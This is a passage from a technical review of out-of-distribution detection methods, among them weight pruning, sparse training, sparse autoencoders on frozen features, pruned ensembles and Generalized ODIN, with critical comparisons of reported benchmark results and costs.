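UMAP detects OOD images better than UM on CIFAR-10 and avoids UM's loss of accuracy, which is 10 points on CIFAR-100. But on CIFAR-100, UMAP improves only FPR95 and slightly lowers AUROC. UMAP cut FPR95 by a relative 28% on CIFAR-10 and 8% on CIFAR-100, while DICE cut it by 22% and 27% in Sun and Li's tests. The OOD sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to expect a trained mask over the whole network to beat a simple ranking of last-layer weights.

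The results for individual OOD sets are more encouraging. On CIFAR-10, UM lowered FPR95 on Places365 from 38.62% to 30.85%, whereas every rule for pruning last-layer weights had worsened detection on Places365. UM did not help on CIFAR-100, the OOD set closest in content to CIFAR-10. FPR95 stayed at about 54.6% and AUROC fell by 0.7 points.

A team that saved its training checkpoints could go back to an earlier one, but it would need OOD images to choose which. Zhu and colleagues report that UM reached a lower FPR95 than early stopping, dropout or weight decay. Fine-tuning with real outlier images brought FPR95 much lower still, to 13.80% on CIFAR-10, and adding UMAP reduced it to 12.21%.

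### One-shot pruning for text

A program that handles customer requests has to recognise requests it has no category for. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The Open-World Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for OOD Intent Classification*, pruned the language model BERT for this purpose. They first fine-tuned BERT on the known request types, known as intents. Then they gave each weight a random gate that is open with probability $\pi_i$, and trained these probabilities with the weights $\theta$ fixed:

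$$\mathbb{E}_M\left[\ell(\theta\odot M)\right]+\lambda\sum_i \pi_i$$

Here $M$ is the mask of open gates, $\ell$ is the classification loss, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for keeping a weight. Gates that contribute little to classification tend to close. The method prunes in one shot, deleting every weight whose probability is below a threshold in a single round. It then resets the remaining weights to their values before fine-tuning and retrains them, so the full method isn't post hoc.

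On CLINC, a collection of requests with 150 intents, the retrained subnetwork had an FPR95 of 13.10% and an AUROC of 96.82%. The unpruned BERT had 17.73% and 95.68% with MSP, but this comparison overstates the benefit of pruning because Zhou and colleagues also divided the subnetwork's logits by a constant before the softmax. ODIN, an older score that does the same, reached 14.40% and 96.11% on the unpruned model. So only about 1.3 points of the 4.6-point drop in FPR95 can safely be attributed to the pruning and retraining.

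Using the same score on the pruned and unpruned networks gives a clearer comparison. With pruning, the energy score's AUROC rose from 86.07% to 89.27% on a set of banking questions and from 90.11% to 91.38% on questions about programming. With RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, most of the improvements in FPR95 were two points or less, which is within the variation between runs. The exception was a Mahalanobis score on the banking questions, which had almost completely failed on the unpruned network. Pruning reduced its FPR95 from 94.12% to 59.30%, close to that of the other scores.

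Zhou and colleagues also offer a proof that the full network is more confident than its subnetwork. As written, its conclusion is that the full network gives label $Y$ at least as high a probability as the subnetwork does. But each network's probabilities sum to one, so the full network can't give every label a higher probability. The experiments are therefore the only real support for the claim.

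They also tried the mask without retraining, which changes no weight values. On CLINC, the masked network still detected OOD requests well and kept its accuracy on known ones. This version is post hoc in the same narrow sense as UMAP. They still prefer to retrain, arguing that the weights can then adapt to the smaller network.

### Sparse autoencoders on frozen features

Three papers from 2026 leave every weight of the classifier in place and train an extra component that translates its features into a sparse form. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a feature vector $x$ into a much longer code $h$, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild $x$ from the code:

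$$h(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathrm{TopK}_k\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\right)\right),\qquad \hat x=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,h(x)+b$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, much as ASH-P does with activations. Unlike ASH-P, TopK is applied to a code whose units were learned so that a few of them are enough to describe an ID image. Training needs only unlabeled ID images.

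Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, trained one on the 768 final features of ViT-B/16, with 7,680 code units of which 128 can be active at a time. They average the codes of each class's training images to get a profile. For a new image, they take the predicted class's strongest 15% of units, rescale the image's activations $P$ and the profile $Q$ so that each sums to one, and compute

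$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

A high score means the image is OOD. If the profile is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), an image with (0.55, 0.35, 0.1) scores 0.006, while one with (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) scores 0.35. Doubling all of an image's activations leaves its score unchanged, so the score does not depend on total activation, which SCALE relies on.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz et al., 2026) presents SAID, which uses several layers of the classifier instead of only the last. SAID trains one autoencoder per chosen layer, measures the cosine similarity between the image's code and the average code of the predicted class, and averages the similarities across layers. Adding intermediate layers improved AUROC on every OOD set. It improved a nearest-neighbour detector that used the raw activations even more, so much of the benefit comes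 from using more layers. Allowing more active units also helped, up to about 448 of 2,048, which suggests that the method's performance doesn't come from extreme sparsity.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, use the autoencoder only to find directions in feature space. Their method, PLUS, takes the 16 code units that are most active on a class and builds a set of perpendicular directions $Q_c$ from their decoder weights. It then measures a Mahalanobis distance along these directions:

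$$z(x)=\left\|\Sigma_c^{-1/2}\left(Q_c^\top(x-b)-\mu_c\right)\right\|^2$$

where $c$ is the predicted class, and $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ are the average and covariance of that class's training images along the 16 directions. PLUS standardises $z$ and adds half of it to the standardised score of any existing detector.

All three papers used OpenOOD's five ImageNet test sets, and their baselines agree closely enough for the results to be comparable. The table gives average AUROC. MDS++ is a Mahalanobis detector on normalised features that needs no trained autoencoder.

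| Detector | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 72.35 | 84.04 |
| DICE | 75.71 | 83.80 |
| MDS++ | 87.92 | 86.96 |
| Oh and colleagues | 87.26 | – |
| SAID | 88.9 | 84.0 |
| Energy + PLUS | 80.82 | 88.05 |
| DICE + PLUS | 82.81 | 87.75 |
| MDS++ + PLUS | 87.79 | 88.56 |

On the transformer, the autoencoder scores are far better than energy or DICE, but MDS++ achieves most of that advantage without an autoencoder. It beats Oh and colleagues' method and comes within a point of SAID. On ResNet-50, SAID is no better than the energy score on these five sets. Karmacharya and colleagues report a higher average for SAID, 89.6% compared with energy's 87.1%, because their average also includes handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and COVID-19 scans, which look nothing like ImageNet.

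They also count corrupted photographs of the familiar classes as OOD, whereas OpenOOD's full-spectrum test counts them as in-distribution, so a detector that does well on one test could do badly on the other. Which behaviour is better depends on whether the system should reject a blurry photograph of a familiar class, such as a dog.

PLUS has the most consistent gains. It raised near-OOD AUROC for all 18 detectors that Shin and Kim tried on all seven networks, though far-OOD performance fell slightly in some cases. With DICE on ResNet-50, near-OOD AUROC rose from 73.08% to 79.37%. On Swin-T, another transformer, PLUS raised DICE's average AUROC from 55.79% to 71.96%, but this was still below the 78.08% that energy reached without PLUS. With PLUS, energy reached 83.34%.

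PLUS may not need a sparse autoencoder. When Shin and Kim instead chose the 16 directions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a class varies most, near-OOD AUROC was about half a point higher on both transformers and 1.5 points lower on ResNet-50 than with the autoencoder. Random directions gave no improvement over MDS++. The improvement depends on using class-specific directions, and the autoencoder is one way to find them.

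These methods count as post hoc because they never change the classifier's weights. They still require training, which takes minutes on cached features and must be repeated whenever the classifier changes.

### Ensembles of pruned networks

Averaging the predictions of several networks usually improves OOD detection, but it multiplies the time and memory needed. Ayle and colleagues used pruning to reduce both. They trained five copies of AlexNet, an older image classifier, on CIFAR-10 after removing 80% of each copy's neurons with CroPit-S, a version of CroPit that deletes whole neurons. Time and memory are relative to one dense network.

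| Model | Accuracy | AUROC on SVHN | Training time | Inference time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dense network | 85% | 83% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five dense networks | 90% | 89% | 5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| Five pruned networks | 88.4% | 89% | 2.7 | 3.8 | 0.42 |

Both ensembles have the same AUROC, so the gain in detection comes from averaging, and pruning only reduces memory use and running time. The saving is greatest in memory, and five pruned networks together need less than half as much as one dense network, but they still take almost four times as long to run. The networks are pruned before training, so the method isn't post hoc.

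They found a similar saving with Bayesian networks, which store a mean and a standard deviation for each weight and average the predictions from several random draws of the weights. In a six-layer convolutional network, removing half of the neurons after training cut inference time from 2.6 to 1.6 times that of an ordinary network, and AUROC on SVHN rose from 87.3% to 88.3%.

*Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (Gabetni, Curci and colleagues, 2025) describes Hydra Ensembles, a method that fits an ensemble into one transformer. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the input. Hydra Ensembles makes three copies of a trained transformer, prunes different heads from each, and fine-tunes the copies separately. It then places the remaining heads side by side in one model and averages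 the copies' other large layers. The merged model takes only 7% longer to run than the original.

They chose the heads in two ways. Taylor pruning removes the heads with the least estimated effect on the classification loss. The "circuit" method looks for the heads that matter for uncertainty, which requires noisy or OOD validation data. The table gives average OOD AUROC:

| Model | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Text (BERT) | Zero-shot ImageNet |
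|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unpruned network | 84.40 | 85.46 | 70.16 | 70.76 |
| Ensemble of unpruned networks | 85.48 | 86.08 | 74.81 | – |
| One network, Taylor pruning | 84.38 | 88.79 | 70.95 | 67.44 |
| One network, circuit pruning | 85.71 | 89.77 | 75.04 | 76.88 |
| Hydra Ensembles, circuit pruning | 86.29 | 89.43 | 77.60 | 76.82 |

Choosing the right heads accounts for most of the improvement. On ImageNet, one circuit-pruned network achieves about 70% of Hydra's gain, and on CIFAR-100 it does slightly better than the merged ensemble. As with Edge-popup, the gain may depend on how closely the validation data resemble the OOD test images.

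Gabetni and colleagues also prove that pruning does more damage on noisy data than on clean data. Let $\delta$ be the change that pruning makes to the weights, $g$ the gradient of the loss on noisy data, and $H_n$ and $H_t$ the matrices of second derivatives on noisy and clean data. If the clean gradient is zero, pruning widens the difference between the noisy and clean losses by approximately

$$g^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top(H_n-H_t)\,\delta$$

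The proof assumes that the first term isn't negative and that $H_n-H_t$ is positive definite, which makes the second term positive. The conclusion therefore follows almost directly from the assumptions. The proof also concerns images that have a correct label, which OOD images lack, so it doesn't show that pruning harms OOD detection.

Hydra Ensembles isn't post hoc for the ordinary image and text classifiers, because it fine-tunes them. The zero-shot version is post hoc, because it uses the pruned heads of CLIP, a model that matches images to written class names, without further training. The choice of heads mattered most in this version. Removing two of every 12 heads by the circuit method raised AUROC by six points and lowered average accuracy from 73.65% to 71.91%. Removing the same number by Taylor pruning lowered AUROC by three points and average accuracy to 60.75%.

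## Retraining with sparsity or a changed architecture

Masking the last layer of a trained classifier changes only how it turns features into a score. Removing weights during training also changes the features, because the earlier layers learn from gradients that pass back through the later weights.

The three-class example from the start shows how. Unit 2 had weights of −0.5 to "cat", 1 to "dog" and 2 to "horse". Training adjusts the earlier layers according to the gradient of the loss with respect to each activation, which for unit $i$ is

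$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_i} = \sum_c W_{ic}\,(p_c - y_c)$$

where $p_c$ is the softmax probability of class $c$, and $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose a photo of a horse gets probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The gradient for unit 2 is −0.1 + 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.7, so training makes the unit more active on horses. Without the weight to "horse", and ignoring the effect on the probabilities, the gradient is +0.1, and training makes the unit less active. Deleting the same weight after training would have left the unit alone.

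Sparse training can fix problems that no last-layer mask can, such as a feature that responds equally to cats and airplanes. It can also lose a feature that would have separated the two.

### Penalties and targeted dropout

One way to get zeros during training is to penalise non-zero weights. An L1 penalty adds the absolute size of every weight to the training loss:

$$\ell(\theta) + \lambda\sum_i |\theta_i|$$

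With an L1 penalty, each training step moves every weight towards zero by the same amount. Weight decay moves weights in proportion to their size, so they get small but rarely reach zero. If the L1 step is 0.001, a weight of 0.01 that does nothing to reduce the loss reaches zero after ten steps. Useful weights stay nonzero but end up smaller than they would without the penalty. In the linear model that Cheng and colleagues analysed, the L1 penalty removed the features that ID and OOD images share. But they considered it unsuitable for deep networks and used pruning for those.

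An L0 penalty is proportional to the number of non-zero weights, regardless of their size. For weights of 3 and 0.1, the L1 penalty is $3.1\lambda$, and deleting the smaller weight lowers it by $0.1\lambda$. The L0 penalty is $2\lambda$, and deleting either weight lowers it by $\lambda$. The number of non-zero weights has no useful gradient, so practical versions use random gates, as Zhou and colleagues did for BERT, but unlike theirs, they learn the weights and gates together.

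Targeted dropout prepares a network for pruning without adding a penalty. At each training step, it takes the smallest weights in a layer, such as the smallest half, and sets each of them to zero with some probability for that step only. In a layer of 1,000 weights, a probability of 0.5 would zero about 250 at each step. The network learns to work without its small weights, so deleting them permanently after training does less damage. Chen and colleagues note that targeted dropout makes later pruning of units and weights work better.

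Sun and Li mention L0 penalties and targeted dropout as ways to make a network sparse but tested neither. The evidence on OOD detection comes from methods that delete weights in rounds or swap connections during training.

### Pruning in rounds and swapping connections

Iterative magnitude pruning with rewinding works as follows:

1. Train the dense network briefly and save its weights.
2. Continue training to the end.
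3. Delete the 20% of remaining weights with the smallest absolute values, ranking all layers together.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved values and return to step 2.

Resetting the weights matters because the sparse network then relearns its features almost from scratch. After nine rounds, $0.8^9$, or about 13%, of the weights remain, and a last training run produces the final network.

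Dynamic sparse training starts with a random sparse network and keeps the number of weights constant, so it never trains a dense one. RigL, a widely used version, deletes the smallest active weights at fixed intervals and activates the same number of missing connections. It picks those with the largest gradients, since they would reduce the loss fastest. In *Calibrating the Rigged Lottery*, Lei, Xu and colleagues (2023) built on RigL and stopped changing the connections near the end of training so that the final weights could settle.

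In a network with 1,000 possible connections and 90% sparsity, 100 connections are active. RigL might delete the 30 weakest and activate 30 inactive ones, whose weights start at zero. An older method, SET, activates new connections at random. GMP and GraNet increase the sparsity gradually within one training run, and GraNet also regrows some connections.

### Average of Pruning

Cheng and colleagues used iterative pruning because of how AUROC changed while they trained an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. At first, accuracy and AUROC rose together. Once the training error was close to zero, test accuracy kept rising but AUROC fell. Near the end, accuracy was stable, but AUROC fluctuated sharply between checkpoints. They found the same pattern on all six older OOD sets and with a wider network. Zhu and colleagues had based Unleashing Mask on a similar late decline.

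Their explanation is that a network with spare capacity memorises its training images late in training and picks up features that are common in all kinds of images. This would also explain why their widest networks were not the best detectors. Average of Pruning (AoP) uses iterative pruning to counter the decline, and weight averaging to counter the jumps. In the last training run, it averages the network's weights after each epoch $t$ from epoch $t_0$ onwards:

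$$\bar\theta_{t+1} = \tau\,\bar\theta_t + (1-\tau)\,\theta_{t+1}, \qquad \tau = \frac{t-t_0}{t-t_0+1}$$

The averaged network uses the plain average of all the weights since $t_0$, which covers the second half of training with 200 epochs and $t_0 = 100$. Cheng and colleagues call this an exponential moving average with a constant $\tau$, but $\tau$ changes with $t$. When they moved the final weights in random directions, AUROC changed much less for the averaged network than for the ordinary one.

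The next table compares dense networks with AoP networks at about 87% sparsity across the whole network. KNN scores an image by its distance to the nearest training features. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the features lie outside the main directions of ID variation. All figures are FPR95 in percent, averaged over the six older sets.

| Network | Score | CIFAR-10, dense | CIFAR-10, AoP | CIFAR-100, dense | CIFAR-100, AoP |
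|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | KNN | 34.42 | 25.30 | 69.72 | 58.01 |
| ResNet-18 | ViM | 32.27 | 25.3 | 72.90 | 59.28 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | KNN | 32.74 | 23.95 | 69.68 | 63.04 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | ViM | 18.35 | 15.83 | 62.41 | 58.71 |

The ResNet-18 figures for AoP on CIFAR-10 are the same for both scores, including the standard deviation of 1.63, so one set is probably a copying error. FPR95 falls in every case, and accuracy barely changes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy drops from 94.98% to 94.89% for the ResNet-18 and rises from 95.70% to 96.00% for the WideResNet.

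FPR95 on CIFAR-10 fell from 35.09% to 25.80% with the largest logit as the score, but only from 50.00% to 45.95% with MSP. AoP also lowered FPR95 from 4.49% to 3.85% for a network that had already trained on outlier images, where there was little room for improvement.

Most of the benefit to MSP seems to come from pruning. On CIFAR-10, pruning alone raised the ResNet-18's AUROC from 91.63% to 92.94%, and adding averaging raised it to 93.32%. The WideResNet's AUROC rose from 91.24% to 93.43% with pruning, and to 93.99% with both. But Cheng and colleagues didn't report averaging without pruning, so averaging might have achieved much of the gain by itself.

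Excess capacity may not fully explain the gains either. AoP raised AUROC by 1.9 points on MobileNet, an architecture designed to be small, but by only 1.0 on the much larger VGG-16.

AoP improved detection much less on ImageNet. Cheng and colleagues pruned 80% of a ResNet-50 in one step, and the energy score's AUROC rose by an average of 0.6 points on Places, SUN and Textures. Pruning in a single step may explain the smaller gain. It could also be that a ResNet-50 usually still misclassifies many ImageNet training images when training ends, so it may never reach the stage where AUROC falls.

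They also compared methods that prune within a single training run. The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at three levels of whole-network sparsity, and accuracy at the highest level.

| Method | 60% | 80% | 90% | Accuracy at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMP | 92.13 | 92.54 | 92.53 | 94.32 |
| RigL | 92.66 | 92.37 | 92.51 | 94.08 |
| GraNet | 93.14 | 92.75 | 92.99 | 94.41 |

If the score is MSP, as in Cheng and colleagues' other ablations, all nine results beat the dense network's 91.63%. They conclude that iterative pruning is better still, but this seems to depend on the averaging, because iterative pruning without it reached 92.94%, level with GraNet.

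The choice of weights to delete still matters when the network can retrain. Deleting random weights in each round led to worse detection than deleting small ones, as it did in Sun and Li's tests on an already trained last layer. Continuing training from the trained weights also worked less well than rewinding them to earlier values. This fits the idea that the network needs to relearn its features, but doesn't prove it. The main direct evidence that the features changed comes from one batch of images, on which the sparse network's features differed more between CIFAR-10 and LSUN than the dense network's did.

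### When sparse training makes detection worse

In *Embracing Unknown Step by Step*, Lei, Xu and colleagues (2024) concluded instead that sparse training makes networks less reliable on OOD images. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with RigL and proposed a remedy called MOON. The table gives AUROC with MSP on OpenOOD's near and far sets.

| Sparsity of the whole network | Near-OOD | Near-OOD, MOON | Far-OOD | Far-OOD, MOON |
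|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.87 | 89.83 | 89.64 | 92.55 |
| 80% | 88.17 | 90.53 | 90.88 | 92.86 |
| 90% | 88.45 | 89.63 | 90.03 | 92.37 |
| 95% | 86.67 | 88.71 | 88.19 | 91.62 |
| 99% | 81.84 | 84.43 | 84.49 | 87.70 |

As sparsity rises from 80% to 99%, near-OOD AUROC falls by 6.3 points and far-OOD AUROC by 6.4. Lei and colleagues argue that missing connections remove paths training could have taken to improve the network, leaving it stuck in poor solutions. The experiments don't test that explanation directly.

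MOON gives the network an extra output for "unknown", with probability $p_{K+1}$ next to the $K$ real classes. No training image ever has this label. Instead, the loss depends on whether the network classifies an image correctly:

$$L = \begin{cases} -\log p_y & \text{if the prediction is correct} \\[4pt] -\left(1+\dfrac{w}{1+w\,p_{K+1}}\right)\log p_y & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class and $w$ controls the strength of the effect. Suppose $w = 1$ and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.2 and a wrong class 0.8. The loss is 2 × 1.61 = 3.22. Moving 0.5 from the wrong class to "unknown" lowers the loss to 2.68. Moving it to the correct class instead would make the prediction right and lower the loss to 0.36. Learning the right answer therefore lowers the loss most, but for images the network can't learn, it can still lower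 the loss by moving probability to "unknown". Lei and colleagues expect OOD images to resemble these hard images and so also get lower probabilities for the real classes.

The network has to learn the easy images first, so $w$ is zero for the first five epochs and then rises steadily, reaching 1 on CIFAR-10. MOON also averages the network's weights over the last 20 of 100 epochs.

MOON raised AUROC by 1.2 to 3.4 points at every sparsity level in the table. The advertised improvement of up to 8.4% is relative and comes from one OOD set, SVHN, at 95% sparsity, where AUROC rose from 86.09% to 93.35%.

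Lei and colleagues' ablations suggest that the method is fragile. At 95% sparsity, plain RigL had a near-OOD AUROC of 86.67%, and MOON raised it to 88.71%. Introducing the new loss after one epoch instead of five gave 85.17%, averaging over two epochs instead of 20 gave 84.77%, and making $w$ almost zero gave 85.76%. Each of these changes alone made the result worse than plain RigL's, so the gain depends on getting several settings right.

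### What reconciles the two

The two groups' results mostly agree where their experiments overlap. Both trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with RigL at 80% and 90% sparsity, and both report higher scores for these networks than for the dense one. The large losses appear only at 95% sparsity and above, which Cheng and colleagues did not test with RigL. When they continued iterative pruning for 15 rounds, to about 96% sparsity, AUROC also rose at first and then fell.

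The claim that sparse training is generally worse comes from a chart in which Lei and colleagues show the dense network above the sparse ones. But in their table, the dense MSP figures, which they took from *OpenOOD*, are lower than those for RigL at 80% and 90% sparsity. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because someone else trained that dense network. The MOON columns are more informative because Lei and colleagues trained both the dense and the sparse versions. In those columns, the network at 80% sparsity performs slightly better than the dense one, and the network at 90% performs about as well.

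At very high sparsity, the network also gets worse at its original task. With SET, accuracy was 94.03% at 80% sparsity, 92.56% at 95% and 87.58% at 99%. At 99%, only about 110,000 of a ResNet-18's roughly 11 million weights remain. Moderate sparsity may remove features that don't help detection, but at extreme sparsity there are too few weights left to describe the classes.

Using MSP as the score exaggerates the loss from sparsity. At 99% sparsity without MOON, the energy score had a near-OOD AUROC of 85.33% and a far-OOD AUROC of 87.73%, only 2.0 and 1.1 points below the figures Lei and colleagues list for energy on the dense network. Replacing MSP with energy helped about as much as retraining the network with MOON and keeping MSP.

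Overconfidence on familiar images doesn't explain poor OOD detection at high sparsity. In their 2023 paper, Lei and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and found that the gap between its confidence and its accuracy widened as sparsity rose to 95%, then initially narrowed. The later SET networks were worst at detecting OOD images at 99% sparsity, but their gap was also smallest there, at 0.025 compared with 0.031 at 80%.

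Training length could also matter, since Cheng and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and Lei and colleagues for 100. Longer training gives a sparse network more time to develop good connections, and it may also give a dense network more time to memorise its training images, which would make pruning look better. The starting point could matter too, because iterative pruning begins with a dense network and can therefore select from connections that are already trained.

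### Generalized ODIN

Retraining can also change the form of the output. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, start from the fact that a classifier's probabilities assume the image is ID. By the rule of conditional probability,

$$p(\text{class}\mid \text{ID}, x) = \frac{p(\text{class and ID}\mid x)}{p(\text{ID}\mid x)}$$

In the paper's example, an OOD image has a joint probability of 0.09 for its best class and a probability of 0.1 of being ID. Dividing the first by the second gives a confidence of 0.9. An ID image with values of 0.81 and 0.9 gets the same confidence, so the quotient can't separate the two images, although either the numerator or the denominator alone could.

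They therefore build each logit as a quotient, $f_c(x) = u_c(x)/g(x)$. One small branch of the network computes $g$ from the penultimate features and keeps it between 0 and 1. Another computes $u_c$ in one of three ways: as an ordinary weighted sum, as the negative squared distance between the features and a learned vector for the class, or as the cosine of the angle between them:

$$u_c(x) = \frac{w_c^\top h(x)}{\lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert h(x)\rVert}$$

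Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so without the denominator $g$, a cosine classifier with ten classes could never be more than about 45% confident. Training on ID images rewards high confidence in the correct class, which the network can reach by raising $u$ or lowering $g$. Raising $u$ is harder on unusual training images, so the network tends to lower $g$ instead. The hope is that OOD images will have low values of both, but Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees this, since the network never sees an OOD image during training.

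At test time, the quotient has done its job, and the detector uses the largest $u_c$ or $g$ as its score. Before computing the final score, it changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score:

$$\hat x = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x S(x)\right)$$

The earlier ODIN method used the same trick because it tends to raise the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images. ODIN chose $\varepsilon$ using OOD images, whereas Generalized ODIN picks whichever of six values raises ID scores the most.

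Sun and Li used the cosine version in their comparison with DICE. On CIFAR-100, DICE's lead in average FPR95 (49.72% compared with 52.87%) is less than two of the standard deviations that DICE showed between runs, and the results for individual OOD sets are far apart:

| OOD set | Generalized ODIN | DICE |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 36.74 | 54.65 |
| LSUN-Crop | 43.15 | 0.93 |
| LSUN-Resize | 40.31 | 49.40 |
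| iSUN | 37.41 | 48.72 |
| Textures | 64.26 | 65.04 |
| Places365 | 95.33 | 79.58 |

Generalized ODIN did better than DICE on four of the six sets. DICE has the better average across all six, but without LSUN-Crop, Generalized ODIN would be ahead, at 54.8% compared with DICE's 59.5%.

On ImageNet, DICE clearly outperformed the retrained network (34.75% compared with 66.07%), which did worse than even the plain energy score on an ordinary network. The pixel changes may be partly responsible. Sun and Li turned these changes off for the original ODIN on ImageNet after finding that they didn't improve it, but for Generalized ODIN they used an $\varepsilon$ of 0.02, the value given by that method's selection rule.

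In a wider comparison, *OpenOOD* found that methods that require training generally did not outperform those applied to a finished classifier. That comparison dates from 2022 and doesn't isolate sparse training, so it doesn't show whether it is better to introduce sparsity during training or afterwards.

### Sparse training compared with post hoc pruning

The percentages in the two kinds of experiments are fractions of different totals. DICE deletes 70% of the weights in ResNet-50's last layer, or about 1.4 million, which is roughly 6% of the network's total of about 25.6 million. Cheng and colleagues deleted 80% of all the weights in the same architecture, about 14 times as many.

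The difference is more extreme for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Its last layer has 512 × 10 = 5,120 weights, so deleting 90% of them removes about 0.04% of the network. A finding that detection gets worse above 95% sparsity in one setting therefore can't be used to choose the best level in the other.

Cheng and colleagues didn't test DICE, so the closest comparison combines results from two papers. Hassan and colleagues applied DICE to ResNet-18s on the older CIFAR suites, where Cheng and colleagues also tested AoP. The unpruned networks in the two papers had similar FPR95.

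| Method and score | ID data | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE, energy | CIFAR-10 | 35.50 | 30.98 |
| AoP, largest logit | CIFAR-10 | 35.09 | 25.80 |
| DICE, energy | CIFAR-100 | 70.21 | 55.66 |
| AoP, KNN | CIFAR-100 | 69.72 | 58.01 |
| AoP, ViM | CIFAR-100 | 72.90 | 59.28 |

On CIFAR-10, retraining lowered FPR95 by about twice as much as the mask did, while on CIFAR-100 the mask did slightly better. The networks and scores differ, so gaps of a few points aren't strong evidence, but retraining shows no consistent advantage. On ImageNet the mask looks much stronger, though the two experiments differ in more than the pruning. Over Places, SUN and Textures, DICE raised the energy score's AUROC by 4.6 points in Sun and Li's tests, compared with 0.6 for AoP in Cheng and colleagues' tests. However, the dense ResNet-50 that Cheng and colleagues used had an average energy AUROC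 of only 70.7% on these sets, compared with 84.9% for Sun and Li's.

Post hoc pruning and sparse training could work together, since a post hoc rule can run on any finished network. Cheng et al. and Lei et al. both combined sparse training with post hoc scores such as KNN, but not with post hoc pruning. Apparently no one has published a test of DICE, ASH or a similar rule on a network trained to be sparse.

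It's hard to predict whether DICE would further improve out-of-distribution detection in a network trained for sparsity. Magnitude pruning keeps large negative weights, which DICE deletes first, so the gains might add up. But if sparse training has already removed the features that produce noise in the logits, DICE might have little left to improve. Researchers could test this by training dense and sparse networks with the same recipe and scoring each with and without the DICE mask.

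### Sparsity and generalisation

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study when a classifier stays accurate after the data change, which is a different question from whether sparse training improves out-of-distribution detection. They prove that, given enough training examples, a learned rule that depends on only $k$ of $n$ features keeps its accuracy on new data if the features used by that rule and the true rule have the same joint distribution as before. The other features can change in any way, and the number of examples needed grows only with $k \log n$.

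Aaronson and colleagues illustrate this with census data. They trained an L1-penalised model on Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then tested it on Texans. As the penalty weakened and the model used more of the 711 available columns, its accuracy on Californians kept rising, but its accuracy on Texans peaked at 86.8% with about 101 columns and then declined.

The same property can be a weakness for OOD detection. A model that ignores most features gives the same output when those features change, which is what a user wants if the person has only moved to Texas. But if an unfamiliar object differs from the training classes only in the ignored features, the model gives the same output as it would for a familiar object, and no score computed from that output can flag it.

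## What each route costs in production

Sun and Li preferred post hoc pruning partly because the cost of retraining in production environments "can be sometimes prohibitive". They gave no figures and didn't say whether they meant computation, staff time or something else. More recently, Shin and Kim recommended post hoc detection for deployment because it needs no retraining, new architecture or extra OOD data. But the DICE, OPNP and ITP experiments all use public benchmarks, so they don't measure what a team running a real system would save.

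### Computation

Xu and Yang timed the preprocessing for three pruning methods on ImageNet with ResNet-50. The table compares their measurements with rough estimates for training the same network on the same kind of GPU.

| Task | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|
| ITP, 30 images per class | 26 seconds (0.0073 hours) |
| ITP, all training images | 14 minutes (0.24 hours) |
| LINe | 7.31 hours |
| OPNP | 8.79 hours |
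| One training run (estimate) | 65 hours |
| Eleven training runs (estimate) | 716 hours |

ITP is much faster than OPNP and LINe mainly because of how those two are implemented. Their implementations run a backward pass and can't batch images, so OPNP processes about 40 images per second, compared with about 1,500 for ITP. Neither OPNP nor LINe needs the backward pass for its ranking, so a better implementation should bring both close to ITP's 14 minutes. DICE isn't in the comparison, but it also needs only one forward pass over the data.

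Using fewer images saves even more. Xu and Yang found that 30 images per class gave almost the same detection results as the full training set. With only two per class, ITP's FPR95 was 28.9%, compared with 22.5% with the full set and 58.4% for the energy score without pruning.

A standard ResNet-50 training run takes an estimated 65 hours, based on ITP's figure of 14 minutes for one forward pass over ImageNet. The estimate assumes that a training step takes about three times as long as a forward pass and that the run covers the data 90 times. Iterative pruning that removes 20% of the remaining weights per round needs eleven rounds to pass 90% sparsity, since 10.7% of the weights remain after ten rounds and 8.6% after eleven. Each round requires its own training run. A team that downloaded its classifier usually lacks the early weights that rewinding requires, so it would also have to train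 the dense network again.

These times are long for one GPU but not obviously prohibitive. If such a GPU rents for a dollar an hour, one run costs about $65 and eleven cost about $716. Some sparse training methods, such as RigL and GraNet, need only one run, and GraNet's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was level with that of iterative pruning without weight averaging. The cost of computation alone isn't enough reason to avoid retraining a model the size of ResNet-50, though it could be for a model thousands of times more expensive to train.

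Training a sparse autoencoder on a frozen classifier's features is much closer to post hoc pruning than to retraining in the computation it needs. Oh and colleagues' autoencoder for ViT-B/16 needs about 35 million multiplications per training example, while the classifier needs about 17.6 billion to process one image. About 500 training passes over stored features therefore take as much computation as extracting the features once. The features for all of ImageNet take up about 4 gigabytes, and training on them takes minutes.

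### Training data and tuning

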